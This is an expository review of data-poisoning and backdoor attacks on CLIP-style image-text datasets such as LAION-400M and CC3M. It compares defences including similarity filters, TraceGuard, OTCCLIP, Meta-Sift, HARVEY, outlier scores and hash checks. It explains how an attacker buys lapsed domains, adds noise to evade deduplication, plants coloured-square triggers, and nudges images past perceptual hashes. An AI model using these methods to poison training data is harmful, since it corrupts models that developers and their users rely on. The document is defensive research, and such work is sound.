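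Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes. A program could keep one copy of the husky and delete the other 999. But Carlini and Terzis point out that developers use deduplication to tidy up data, not as a security measure. An attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, which changes its hash without weakening the attack. A program that looks for similar pictures would be harder to evade, but they argue that an attacker could still design pictures to fool it.

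*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) offers some indirect evidence about deduplication. It studies attacks that insert false entries into a database of pictures and text that a system searches to answer questions. Removing images with matching SHA-256 hashes weakened an attack that used identical copies, but had no effect on one that used varied pictures. There seems to be no equivalent test for CLIP training, so it is still unclear how much deduplication would help against the LAION-400M attack.

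The evidence on similarity filters is better. LAION used one when it built the list, and a user can run it again on the downloaded images. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter against the targeted attack of Carlini and Terzis on 100,000 pairs from CC3M. It removed every poisoned pair and 4.8% of the clean ones, and the attack then failed completely. VDC, a more elaborate method that asks a vision-language model whether the picture and text agree, did about as well as random deletion, removing 32% of the poisoned pairs and 31% of the clean ones.

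Developers could therefore probably have stopped the LAION-400M attack, in the form that Carlini and colleagues tested, by repeating LAION's filtering step with a CLIP model that was not itself poisoned. This precaution seems to take little extra effort for anyone already downloading the images.

But an attacker can also use pictures that fit their captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a "clean-label" backdoor, in which the attacker adds the trigger to pictures whose captions already contain the target word. Someone who controls a thousand web addresses with apple captions could serve real photographs of apples, each with a small coloured square in the corner. The captions would still be accurate, so the filter would be unlikely to remove the pictures. If the attack worked, the model would learn to associate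 the square with apples and might then label a picture of a husky with the same square as an apple.

Across the 19 attacks that Li and colleagues tested, the similarity filter removed an average of only 37% of the poisoned examples. Against one attack on CLIP, it removed 1%. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes the same difficulty with image generators. The attacker inserts a logo into many otherwise normal training pictures, and the logo is hard to detect with a filter that scores one picture at a time. GPT-4o could detect the logo when the researchers showed it several pictures together.

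Li and colleagues' method, TraceGuard, also looks for patterns across the dataset, such as whether similar pictures have similar captions. It removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, along with 5.4% of the clean ones. But when the researchers varied the poisoning rate for one backdoor attack, TraceGuard missed the poisoned examples at every rate they tried below 5%. The twenty attacks on LAION-400M had a combined poisoning rate of 0.005%. TraceGuard also removed between 5% and 20% of the data in datasets that contained no poison.

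Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough either. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), TraceGuard removed 91% of them, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before. A split-view attacker could not carry out this particular attack, which works through captions.

Repeated patterns can get through ordinary data preparation even when nobody is trying to hide them. Huang and colleagues found a backdoor in the original CC3M data that had apparently arisen by accident, and a popular model released by OpenCLIP had learned it.

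### New captions and resistant training

Developers can also stop relying on the listed captions. RoCLIP, a training method from 2023, keeps a changing pool of captions from the dataset and periodically pairs each picture with the one that seems to fit best. The husky picture should then get a caption about a dog, which breaks its link with apples.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed a finer-grained version of RoCLIP, called OTCCLIP, in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*. RoCLIP compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, and can miss details. OTCCLIP compares patches of the picture with individual words. For each caption in a pool of 10,000, it finds the way of matching all the patches to all the words that gives the lowest total dissimilarity, then picks the caption with the lowest total. The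 vector of this new caption replaces *v*ᵢ in the loss above.

On a million pairs from CC3M, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 94% to zero. On two smaller datasets, the rate fell from 69% to 6% and from 75% to zero. Li and colleagues did not test OTCCLIP, but both teams tested RoCLIP and another method, SafeCLIP, and got very different results. The table shows how many percentage points each defence cut from the success rate of targeted attacks.

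| Defence | What it does | Reduction in Li and colleagues (100,000 pairs) | Change in normal accuracy in Li and colleagues | Reduction in Zhang and colleagues (1 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | Removes badly matched pairs before training | 100 | +3.2 | not tested |
| VDC | Asks a vision-language model to check each pair | 0 | +2.7 | not tested |
| CleanCLIP | Retrains each encoder separately on clean data | 0 | +0.5 | not tested |
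| RoCLIP | Gives pictures new captions from a pool | 0 | −13.0 | 37.5 |
| SafeCLIP | Matches pictures to captions only for pairs that look safe | 12.5 | −76.8 | 87.5 |
| OTCCLIP | Gives pictures new captions by comparing patches and words | not tested | not tested | 93.8 |

Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. SafeCLIP sets aside pairs that look risky, and Zhang and colleagues note that these can include more than 70% of the clean data. With only 100,000 pairs in total, that may leave too little to learn from, which would fit the collapse in normal accuracy. Each team also compared rival methods with its own.

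Neither set of results provides much evidence about training on hundreds of millions of pairs. Zhang and colleagues give their poisoning rate for targeted attacks as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, so it was either 200 or 2,000 times the share that Carlini and colleagues used per target. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra computation their matching step needs could become a problem on large datasets.

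Using a model to recaption every picture after the download should have a similar effect to OTCCLIP, because the husky's new caption would probably describe a dog. Nobody appears to have tested this against a split-view attack. A developer who mixes old and new captions would keep some of the poisoned pairs. New captions would also do little against the clean-label backdoor, because the model would still correctly describe an apple when the picture has a coloured square in the corner.

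## Annotation records used as a clean reference

A developer who keeps the listed captions can also use the list's tags and scores to decide which downloads to trust. The annotation record then serves as a clean reference, meaning data or records that the developer assumes nobody has tampered with and uses to judge other data. This assumption holds in a split-view attack because the attacker cannot edit the list. However, the file that a caption, tag or score describes may no longer be at the listed address.

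### What a record is evidence of

An annotation record is evidence that someone or something once associated *c* with *x*. The quality of that evidence depends on who or what did the checking. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) points out that people filtered image search results for ImageNet, whereas a CLIP model did the filtering for LAION. Schuhmann and colleagues call CLIP's similarity score a "useful but imperfect heuristic" for deciding what to include.

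An annotation record is weaker evidence of what a particular model learned from. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* introduces LAION-mi, a dataset for testing whether someone can tell which images the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on. The researchers took the supposed training images from LAION-5B, but could not guarantee that the model had trained on all of them, because the content at a web address can change or disappear.

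Suppose a developer looks through some downloads and finds a picture of a husky with the caption "apples from our orchard". This could have happened in at least three ways:

- the orchard's owner gave a picture of their dog the wrong alt-text, so *c* never described *x*;
- the owner later put a picture of the dog at the address where the apples used to be, so *c* described *x* but does not describe *x*′;
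- a stranger bought the orchard's lapsed domain and put the husky there to poison a model.

The developer sees the same picture and caption each time. To recognise a label error, they need to know what *x* was. To tell a harmless change from an attack, they also need to know who made the change and why. The list contains none of this. (LAION's similarity filter would probably have rejected a label error as obvious as this one, but not a subtler one.)

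### Labels that were wrong from the start

ImageNet comes as stored images, so changes to websites cannot have caused its wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven trained annotators reviewed its validation set, which researchers use to compare models. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images fitted more than one label. The original label usually came from the search query that had found the image, and often did not match the most prominent object.

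Some of the errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier". Others would pass almost any check, such as a photograph of a sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators confirmed the error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Corrected labels are also open to dispute. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses two relabelings of ImageNet that disagree on 14% of the images. Volkov and colleagues cite a case study in which annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o's answers had differed from theirs. The annotators accepted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time. Other datasets also contain label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten test sets.

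Scraped captions are probably less reliable than these labels. Even if only 1% of the captions in LAION-400M were wrong, it would contain about 4 million accidental errors, and the 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced for each target would be hard to find among them. Models tolerate random errors well because these pull them in many different directions, but the poisoned pairs do more damage because they all pull in the same direction.

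### Content that changes without an attacker

Websites often re-encode, crop or resize their images, or upload sharper versions. In CC3M, most of the images still online no longer match the hashes of the originals. These changes rarely make a caption wrong, but other harmless changes do. When Huang and colleagues looked for unusual images in their download of CC3M, they found pictures with the message "this image is no longer available". Each still had the caption of the picture it replaced.

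Pages also disappear. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes a dataset with its own image archive, cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. A missing image is less of a problem than a placeholder, because a placeholder gives the model a false image-text pair.

Changed content is easily mistaken for label errors. For *Theia*, two models captioned the images downloaded from Incidents1M, and another model, which could not see the images, checked whether the captions mentioned the disasters people had labelled. It found only 46% of the labels in the captions. The paper attributes the low figure to cautious captions and inconsistent original annotation. That may be right, but images that had changed since they were labelled would produce the same mismatch.

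### Looking for a real attack

To find out whether anyone had already carried out a split-view attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. They used WHOIS records, which list registration details, to find the date of each domain's last purchase. To detect changed images, they needed a record of the originals, and they had a much better one for CC3M than for LAION-400M.

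For CC3M, the researchers had the original images and compared them with new downloads from every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Only one domain had both a new owner and images that no longer resembled the originals. The new owner was a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that point would have got advertisements paired with the original images' captions, although the squatter was probably not trying to poison the dataset.

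The researchers also compared cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change. This turned up two more domains that seemed to have new owners, but the owners were the same. Their DNS records had lapsed for a time, and they had re-encoded their images.

For LAION-400M, nobody had saved the original images, only their CLIP embeddings, the vectors a CLIP model had computed from them. The researchers compared these with embeddings of the images they had downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted an image as modified if the cosine similarity was below 0.99.

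| Download | Modified images | Share of the dataset | Domains with at least one modified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 175 million | 43% | 4.1 million of 5.6 million |
| August 2022 | 183 million | 45% | 4.2 million of 5.6 million |

These figures probably overstate how much the websites had changed. The April download came five months after the dataset's release, and the count rose by only 8 million in the following four months. If websites had modified 175 million images by April, the August figure should have been much higher. A threshold of 0.99 is strict, so small differences in how LAION and the researchers resized or compressed the images might have been enough to cross it.

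There were too many modified images to inspect them all, so the researchers checked a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images. None appeared malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were for sale or had removed their content.

This search could have missed an attack in several ways. If someone had spread 1,000 poisoned images over 100 small domains, a random sample of 3,000 out of 4.2 million domains would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of those 100. The search also required a change of owner, so it would have missed a hacked website. An attacker who restored the original picture and added a small trigger might have kept the similarity above 0.99. Altered images served only between April and August would not have appeared in either download.

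The result is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody had bought CC3M's larger lapsed domains to poison the dataset, but much weaker evidence about LAION-400M. It also covers only the period before Carlini and colleagues published the method.

### Old tags on new files

LAION's tags for adult content, watermarks and toxicity are meant to help later users filter the dataset, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Filtering the list before downloading saves time because the user doesn't fetch the unwanted images.

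Suppose LAION tagged the dog breeder's photograph as safe and gave it a similarity of 0.34 to its caption. The breeder's domain lapses, and a stranger puts a pornographic picture at the address. A user then selects every entry with a safe tag and a similarity above 0.32. The pornographic picture passes both tests, as a placeholder would, because the tag and the score were computed from the original photograph of the husky. An attacker can also read the published values and choose addresses that common filters are likely to keep.

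Quality scores become outdated in the same way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model whose scores LAION used to select images for the LAION-Aesthetics dataset. If the image at a selected image's web address changes, the new image stays in the dataset without being scored.

The remedy is to run the classifiers again on the downloaded files. It is safer to discard an image if either its old or its new tag is unsafe, because the new tags alone would let through the harmless pictures that Carlini and colleagues put in place of images tagged "UNSAFE".

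Old similarity scores can also help detect changed images. If the same CLIP model gave a pair 0.34 at collection and gives it 0.29 now, the image has probably changed, even if 0.29 passes the filter. But an attacker who adds a small trigger to a suitable picture may barely affect the score.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer could also have people inspect some of the data. Suppose an attacker has replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images, and the developer inspects 10,000 downloaded images at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is

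1 − (1 − 1,000/408,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. For an even chance, the developer would have to inspect about 283,000 images, and for a 95% chance about 1.2 million.

If the developer reads 10,000 captions, tags and scores without opening the files, the probability of detecting the poisoning is zero. Reading all 408 million would not change that, because the attacker did not alter any of them.

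To be detected, a poisoned image in the sample also has to look suspicious. One husky with a caption about apples looks like an ordinary mistake. A thousand copies of it would look suspicious, but a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain even two.

### Defences that start from a trusted set

Many defences against poisoning require a small set of examples that the developer knows to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) calls this the base set. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a pattern that makes a model give the same answer for many clean images. Such a pattern is probably a backdoor trigger, so Neural Cleanse adds it to some of the clean images and retrains the model until the pattern no longer affects its answers. MW-Net, a method for training on data with wrong labels, uses the base set to decide how much weight to give each training example.

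Zeng and colleagues tested what happens to five such defences when a few poisoned examples get into the base set.

| Defence | Measure | With a clean base set | With some poisoned examples | Poisoned examples in the base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Ability to recognise poisoned models (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
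| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

A single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector useless. I-BAU works similarly to Neural Cleanse but adds the trigger to fewer images, which is probably why it failed with fewer poisoned examples.

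If a developer selected entries for the base set by their high similarity scores in the list, those scores would apply to *x*, but the defence would use *x*′. The developer has to select entries based on the downloaded files.

### Can people or programs choose a clean set?

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. Three inspectors judged whether each image in a set was clean and matched its label.

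The inspectors caught about 92% of the poisoned examples when the attack changed only the label, and about 89% when it changed both the label and the image. When the attack altered the image slightly and left the label alone, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

A split-view attacker cannot change labels, but replacing a whole picture produces the same visible mismatch as a wrong label. The inspectors' good results with wrong labels therefore suggest that people would usually notice a husky among pictures of apples, while their poor results with faint triggers suggest that people would usually miss one added to a picture of an apple. If people missed 86% of such triggers in the LAION-400M audit, the chance of catching one would drop from 2.4% to about 0.3%. The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images, which would mean about 900 false alarms in a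 sample of 10,000. People might do better with larger pictures, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

Five existing programs did not solve the problem either, and sometimes did worse than random selection. One chose the images closest to the estimated centre of each class. In a test where 90% of the target class was clean, every image it chose from that class was poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues then developed Meta-Sift, which relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should make poor predictions about poisoned data. It looks for a way to split the dataset *D* into a training part *B* and a remainder, so that a model trained on *B* does as badly as possible on the remainder:

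B* = argmax over B of Σ L(θ*(B), z), summed over the examples z in D outside B,

where θ*(B) is the model that minimises the loss L on B. Meta-Sift also requires *B* to contain most of the data, because otherwise the poisoned part could become the training part.

Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, because trying every possible split would take far too long. A small neural network learns to set the weights from the examples' losses. Meta-Sift repeats this several times, then scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images and averages the results. The examples with the highest average weights in each class become the base set.

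For all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It also succeeded on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. When I-BAU used Meta-Sift's selection as its base set, it reduced the success of one attack from 97% to 11%, slightly better than with a clean set chosen at random. Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat Meta-Sift by adding noise designed to raise the weights of the poisoned images, but the 1,000 images it chose were still clean.

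Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a base set but too little to train a good model. It also assumes that every image belongs to one of a fixed number of classes, which is not true of images with free-form captions.

For LAION-400M, choosing a clean set may be easier than these tests suggest. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, about 20,000 of the 408 million images were poisoned, so 1,000 images chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of all being clean. The risk is greater if the developer needs examples of a particular thing. If 100,000 captions mentioned apples and an attacker had replaced 1,000 of those images, a base set of 1,000 apple images would contain about ten poisoned ones. In the test of MNTD, ten in 1,000 was enough to do serious damage.

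### Finding poison without a trusted set

Other methods don't need a base set. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, which deliberately trains a model to learn the backdoor and then uses that model to find the poisoned examples. This works because models usually learn a trigger more easily than they learn to recognise ordinary objects.

HARVEY first trains a model on all the data and selects the half of the examples with the lowest loss, which should include most of the poisoned ones. It then trains a new model on these suspects and makes it unlearn the rest. The loss it uses to sort the examples is

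L = C(1 − p),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the listed label and *C* is a constant. Examples with a loss below *C*/2, meaning that *p* is above one half, become the new suspects. The half of them with the lowest loss are the training data for the next round. After 20 rounds the model has learned the backdoor well but is poor at everything else. HARVEY uses the model from the first round to recover clean examples that are still among the suspects, discards the other suspects, and trains the final model on what remains.

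In the main tests, on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, HARVEY reduced the success rate of all six attacks to below 2% with little loss of accuracy. Each of the four rival methods let at least one attack succeed more than 85% of the time. HARVEY took a little under twice as long as ordinary training.

But most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, about 2,000 times the rate in the LAION-400M experiment. HARVEY also worked at some lower rates, but it is unclear whether a model could learn a backdoor from so few examples early enough for the first split to include them. Like Meta-Sift, HARVEY was designed for images with fixed labels.

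Huang and colleagues developed a method for CLIP itself. They train a CLIP model on the untrusted data and look for images whose vectors are unusually far from their neighbours. Poisoned images tend to form a tight group far from everything else, so in the full dataset each would have other poisoned images as neighbours. In a small random batch, however, a poisoned image will usually be the only one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance of this in a batch of 1,024 is 90%.

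One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the distance *d* from an image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of those *k* neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o.

An image in a normal neighbourhood scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher. With *k* set to 16 and a ResNet-50 image encoder, a poisoned image from a targeted attack had a 99.96% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. For the clean-label backdoor, the chance was 97%, but it fell to 71% with a ViT-B-16 encoder. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data, even if the final model has another encoder.

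They then used a refined version of this score to remove the most isolated 10% of a poisoned copy of CC3M, and trained a new model on the rest. The table compares the success rates of five attacks on this model with their success rates under RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which keep the poisoned data but change how the model is trained.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Removing outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
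| Targeted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small patch as trigger | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 95% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Several triggers and labels | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |

Normal accuracy barely changed, and removing outliers worked well against every attack tested here. The comparison with SafeCLIP is not settled, because SafeCLIP did much better against targeted attacks when Zhang and colleagues tested it as a rival to their own method, OTCCLIP.

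It is also the most promising of these methods for LAION-400M, where the lower poisoning rate should help by making two poisoned images even less likely to share a batch. However, the score cannot pick out the poisoned images precisely. Even if it worked as well as it did on CC3M, about 160,000 clean images would outrank a typical poisoned one, so a developer would have to discard a lot of data to be safe. Scoring CC3M took only 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the developer must first train a model on the poisoned data and then train another on the cleaned data.

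Huang and colleagues found outliers in the original CC3M, including the "no longer available" placeholders, which are harmless but worth removing. The outliers also included the source of the accidental backdoor, 798 similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". When the researchers reconstructed a trigger from these pictures and added it to other images, their own CLIP model matched 92% of those images to the cake caption, and a public OpenCLIP model matched 99%. The caption may correctly describe all 798 pictures, in which case checking the files against their records would not have removed them.

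## Hash checks on Conceptual Captions and later datasets

A hash check tests only whether a file has changed, whereas filters and outlier scores estimate whether a picture looks suspicious. Adding a coloured square to one photograph among 400 million changes that file's cryptographic hash, and so does replacing the whole picture. However, the hash also changes if a website merely recompresses the photograph.

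### How the check works

Let H be a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The check that Carlini and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. At time *t*, the maintainer downloads *x* and computes *h* = H(*x*).
2. The maintainer publishes (*url*, *c*, *h*) instead of (*url*, *c*).
3. At time *t*′, the user's software downloads *x*′ and computes H(*x*′).
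4. If H(*x*′) equals *h*, the software keeps *x*′. Otherwise it discards the file.

A stranger who buys the dog breeder's domain has no practical way to make another picture with the same hash as the husky photograph, so the software discards any substitute. The hashes also take up little space. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all 12.8 billion entries in CommonPool would fill about 410 gigabytes. The images take up 450 terabytes, according to the DataComp README, the instructions that come with the download software.

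If the hashes match, *x*′ is the same file as *x*, so the caption describes it as well as it did originally. The check does nothing about captions that were wrong from the start. It also wouldn't remove the accidental birthday-cake backdoor, because those pictures were in the original CC3M. If an attacker had already replaced a picture before time *t*, the maintainer would record the hash of the poisoned file, and the check would then accept only that file.

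The check also depends on the list being unaltered, because someone who can change the list can replace *h* with the hash of their own picture, or leave the picture alone and change the caption.

Hashes that a maintainer adds years after release give less protection. LAION-400M now has SHA-256 hashes, but nobody saved its original image files, so the hashes probably come from a later download. They can reveal changes made after that download but not before it. Carlini and colleagues also published a backup set of hashes for datasets where they had "(near-)original data".

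The choice of hash function matters too. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on stored training images, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker may easily alter a poisoned file to match an original's hash under MD5, an older function. This overstates the known weakness, because people can readily make two files with the same MD5 hash but have no practical method for matching a file that somebody else made. With MD5, but not SHA-256, an attacker who already owned a website before the maintainer visited it could still prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, show the maintainer the first, and serve the second to everyone afterwards.

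### What the check costs on CC3M

CC3M is a good test because Carlini and colleagues had the original files from 2018. Of about 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million of those had the same hash as before. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available, compared with about 0.4 million already lost to dead links.

Nearly all of the 1.8 million images were probably harmless, since the earlier search of CC3M's larger domains had found no sign of a real attack. Even an attacker who had spent $1,000 on CC3M domains would have controlled at most roughly 2,600 images. The check would then have thrown away about 680 other images for each poisoned one.

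Nobody appears to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy by training one model on the matching images and another on everything still online. Carlini and colleagues infer a loss of usefulness from the number of images lost, which is an imperfect guide. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compared datasets using the same model design and amount of training. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 72.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and one trained on LAION-2B, which has nearly six times as many pairs, classified 73.1% correctly. A model trained on the paper's own selection of 1.4 billion pairs from CommonPool's 12.8 billion reached 79.2%.

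This suggests that a very large dataset could lose more than half of its images without much harm, though the comparison is rough because LAION had also filtered the two lists differently. A hash check would not necessarily improve a model, because it selects images that websites have not changed, whereas Gadre and colleagues selected images that fitted their captions and resembled those in ImageNet. CC3M is also much smaller, so losing images matters more. CLIP's original training set had 400 million pairs, and 1.1 million is very few for training such a model from scratch.

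The check may also change what the dataset covers. A shop that moves to new software might re-encode all its pictures, which would then fail the check, while those on an abandoned hobby page would still pass. The remaining images could therefore come disproportionately from neglected websites, and a subject that appeared mainly on one active site could disappear from the dataset.

Hash checks should reject fewer images from newer datasets. If the CC3M files changed at a steady rate, about 18% of the still-unchanged files changed each year, so someone downloading a dataset a few months after its release might lose only a few per cent of the images. The real rate probably varies a lot between websites. Some produce a slightly different file for each visitor, and those images would fail the check even on the first day.

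### Using mismatches without discarding them all

Users could accept the 1.1 million matching images and run the similarity filter and outlier detection only on the other 1.8 million, rather than discard them all. A faint trigger might still get through, but only in an image that had changed.

Registration dates could narrow the search further. Only three of CC3M's larger domains had both changed files and an apparently new owner, so a user who discarded mismatched files only from such domains would have lost very little data. This filter targets the cheapest form of the attack, buying a domain, but would not stop someone who hacked a website instead.

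The matching images could also supply the base set that defences such as Neural Cleanse need. A later domain owner cannot have changed images that still match their 2018 hashes, so a thousand of them would be free of split-view poisoning, though they could contain poison from before 2018.

### Perceptual hashes and hashes of the caption

A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. A typical program shrinks the picture, discards the colour, measures the broad patterns of light and dark, and records each measurement as a bit. The user accepts a file if its hash differs from the published one by only a few bits. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

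Such a check would keep most of the images that websites had merely compressed or resized. It would also catch many accidental replacements, such as a squatter's advertisements or a notice that an image is no longer available. It is much weaker against a deliberate attack, because small changes to a picture cause small changes in the measurements. An attacker can adjust the husky picture a little at a time until its hash is close to that of the apple photograph it replaces. This doesn't work with SHA-256, because any change produces a completely different hash and the attacker can't tell whether they are getting closer.

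Carlini and colleagues cite three studies of attacks on perceptual hashing and conclude that switching to it would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. They did not test this on a dataset, and list it as a question for future research. An attacker planting a backdoor may not need to design a picture carefully. If they have a copy of the original apple photograph, they can add a small square in one corner and hardly change the broad patterns of light and dark.

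One version of LAION-5B had hashes that could not protect the images because, according to Carlini and colleagues, LAION computed them only from the text of each address and caption. Suppose the entry for the husky has the hash H(*url*, *c*). The stranger who buys the domain changes neither *url* nor *c*, so the hash stays correct whatever picture the server returns. Such a hash can help match entries between two tables or reveal that someone has edited a caption.

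A user could make a similar mistake with CommonPool. Participants list the samples they have selected by identifier, and the DataComp README describes these identifiers as 128-bit hashes. They are half the length of a SHA-256 hash and are not the hashes that the maintainers released for checking images.

### Which datasets have hashes, and who checks them

FaceScrub and PubFig, two of the oldest datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, already had cryptographic hashes of their images. But neither came with an official download program, and among the six most popular third-party scripts for each dataset, the researchers found only one that could check the hashes.

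Before publishing, the researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. The maintainers of six datasets added them, and two other datasets already had hashes, so only VGG Face and COYO-700M remained without cryptographic hashes. The table shows these changes along with four datasets from 2023.

| Dataset | Published hashes of images | Checking during download |
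|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic | On by default in one of six popular scripts |
| PubFig | Cryptographic, added in version 1.2 | A separate step with one of six popular scripts |
| CC3M and Conceptual 12M | SHA-256, added after disclosure | Optional in img2dataset |
| LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after disclosure | Optional in img2dataset |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual only | No cryptographic check possible |
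| DataComp CommonPool | SHA-256, from its release in 2023 | Optional in img2dataset |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | None by the revised paper | Not possible without hashes |

Published hashes are not always easy to find. Google Research's *Conceptual 12M* (2021) provides them in a separate 2.12-gigabyte file, credited to Carlini, so a user who downloads only the main file gets image URLs and captions but no hashes. For CC3M, Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* explains how software selected and rewrote the captions but does not mention hashes.

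Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset. It protects only people who turn it on, although the researchers wrote that it prevented the attack for anyone using the tool. The option is still off by default in version 1.47.0, which was current in October 2026. The img2dataset README recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the images it removes are still good. The README's sample command uses MD5, although the tool also supports SHA-256.

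By default, img2dataset also computes the SHA-256 hash of each original image file during download and saves it with the other metadata. The stored images can't be used for a later check because the tool normally resizes and re-encodes them. But a user who kept the metadata can compare the saved hashes with the published ones and remove any mismatches before training, without downloading the images again.

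CommonPool was the first large test of whether new datasets would adopt the defence. Gadre and colleagues released SHA-256 hashes from the start to protect against poisoning, citing Carlini and colleagues. In their 2025 audit, Hong and colleagues also list an image hash among the metadata. But users following the DataComp README run a script that calls img2dataset, and the README has no instructions for checking hashes. In July 2023 the script left the checking option unset, so the published hashes did not protect anyone who followed the instructions at that time.

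Nobody appears to have surveyed hash use in image datasets released in 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how common it has become. Some datasets avoid the problem of optional checks by making the hash part of the address, an approach known as content addressing. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training software to detect dog droppings, does this. Unlike an ordinary web address, a content address depends on the file's contents, so the download software can recognise a wrong file without consulting a separate list. The maintainers also offer the dataset through Hugging Face for convenience, but encourage researchers to cite the hashes.

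Content addressing works only while somebody keeps the original file available, so it is better suited to people who can distribute their own photographs than to projects like LAION, which index other people's pictures.

Files in research repositories are far more stable than images on ordinary websites. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) compared 5,935 files from 37 releases of battery measurements with the hashes published by their hosts, and all of them matched. A hash check discards no data when the host keeps its files unchanged. But it protects less against a dishonest host here than it does with LAION, because the same host supplies both the file and the hash and could replace both. LAION's hashes come from the dataset's maintainer, so a website's new owner can change a picture but not its hash.

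### Is an attack interesting if a standard defence stops it?

The paper by Carlini and colleagues appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, with a summary of the reviewers' opinions and a reply. The reviewers praised the paper's measurements and concrete examples, but argued that an attack paper should either break existing defences or expose a vulnerability that researchers had overlooked. They thought it did neither, because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing.

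The authors replied that this was true of "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared split-view poisoning to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. SQL injection still matters because programmers often fail to use the reliable defence against it. The authors also pointed out that, after they had made the problem public, three new datasets appeared without hashes.

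The claim about every large dataset is too strong, because CommonPool had SHA-256 hashes in 2023. It had them because of this research, which supports the case for publishing the paper. The authors seem to have the better argument on the main point. The reviewers are right that the paper breaks no established security mechanism, and programmers had known for decades about the gap between checking a resource and using it. But dataset maintainers had overlooked how that gap applied to their work, and the paper showed that exploiting it could cost as little as $60.

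The comparison with SQL injection also understates the difficulty. Programmers can usually prevent SQL injection without losing legitimate data, but a strict hash check would have discarded most of the live images in CC3M. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" itself makes a similar point, explaining that LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. It says hashes shrink CC3M by a factor of three, but part of that reduction comes from dead links, which would have been lost anyway. The check alone reduces the live images by a factor of about 2.6.

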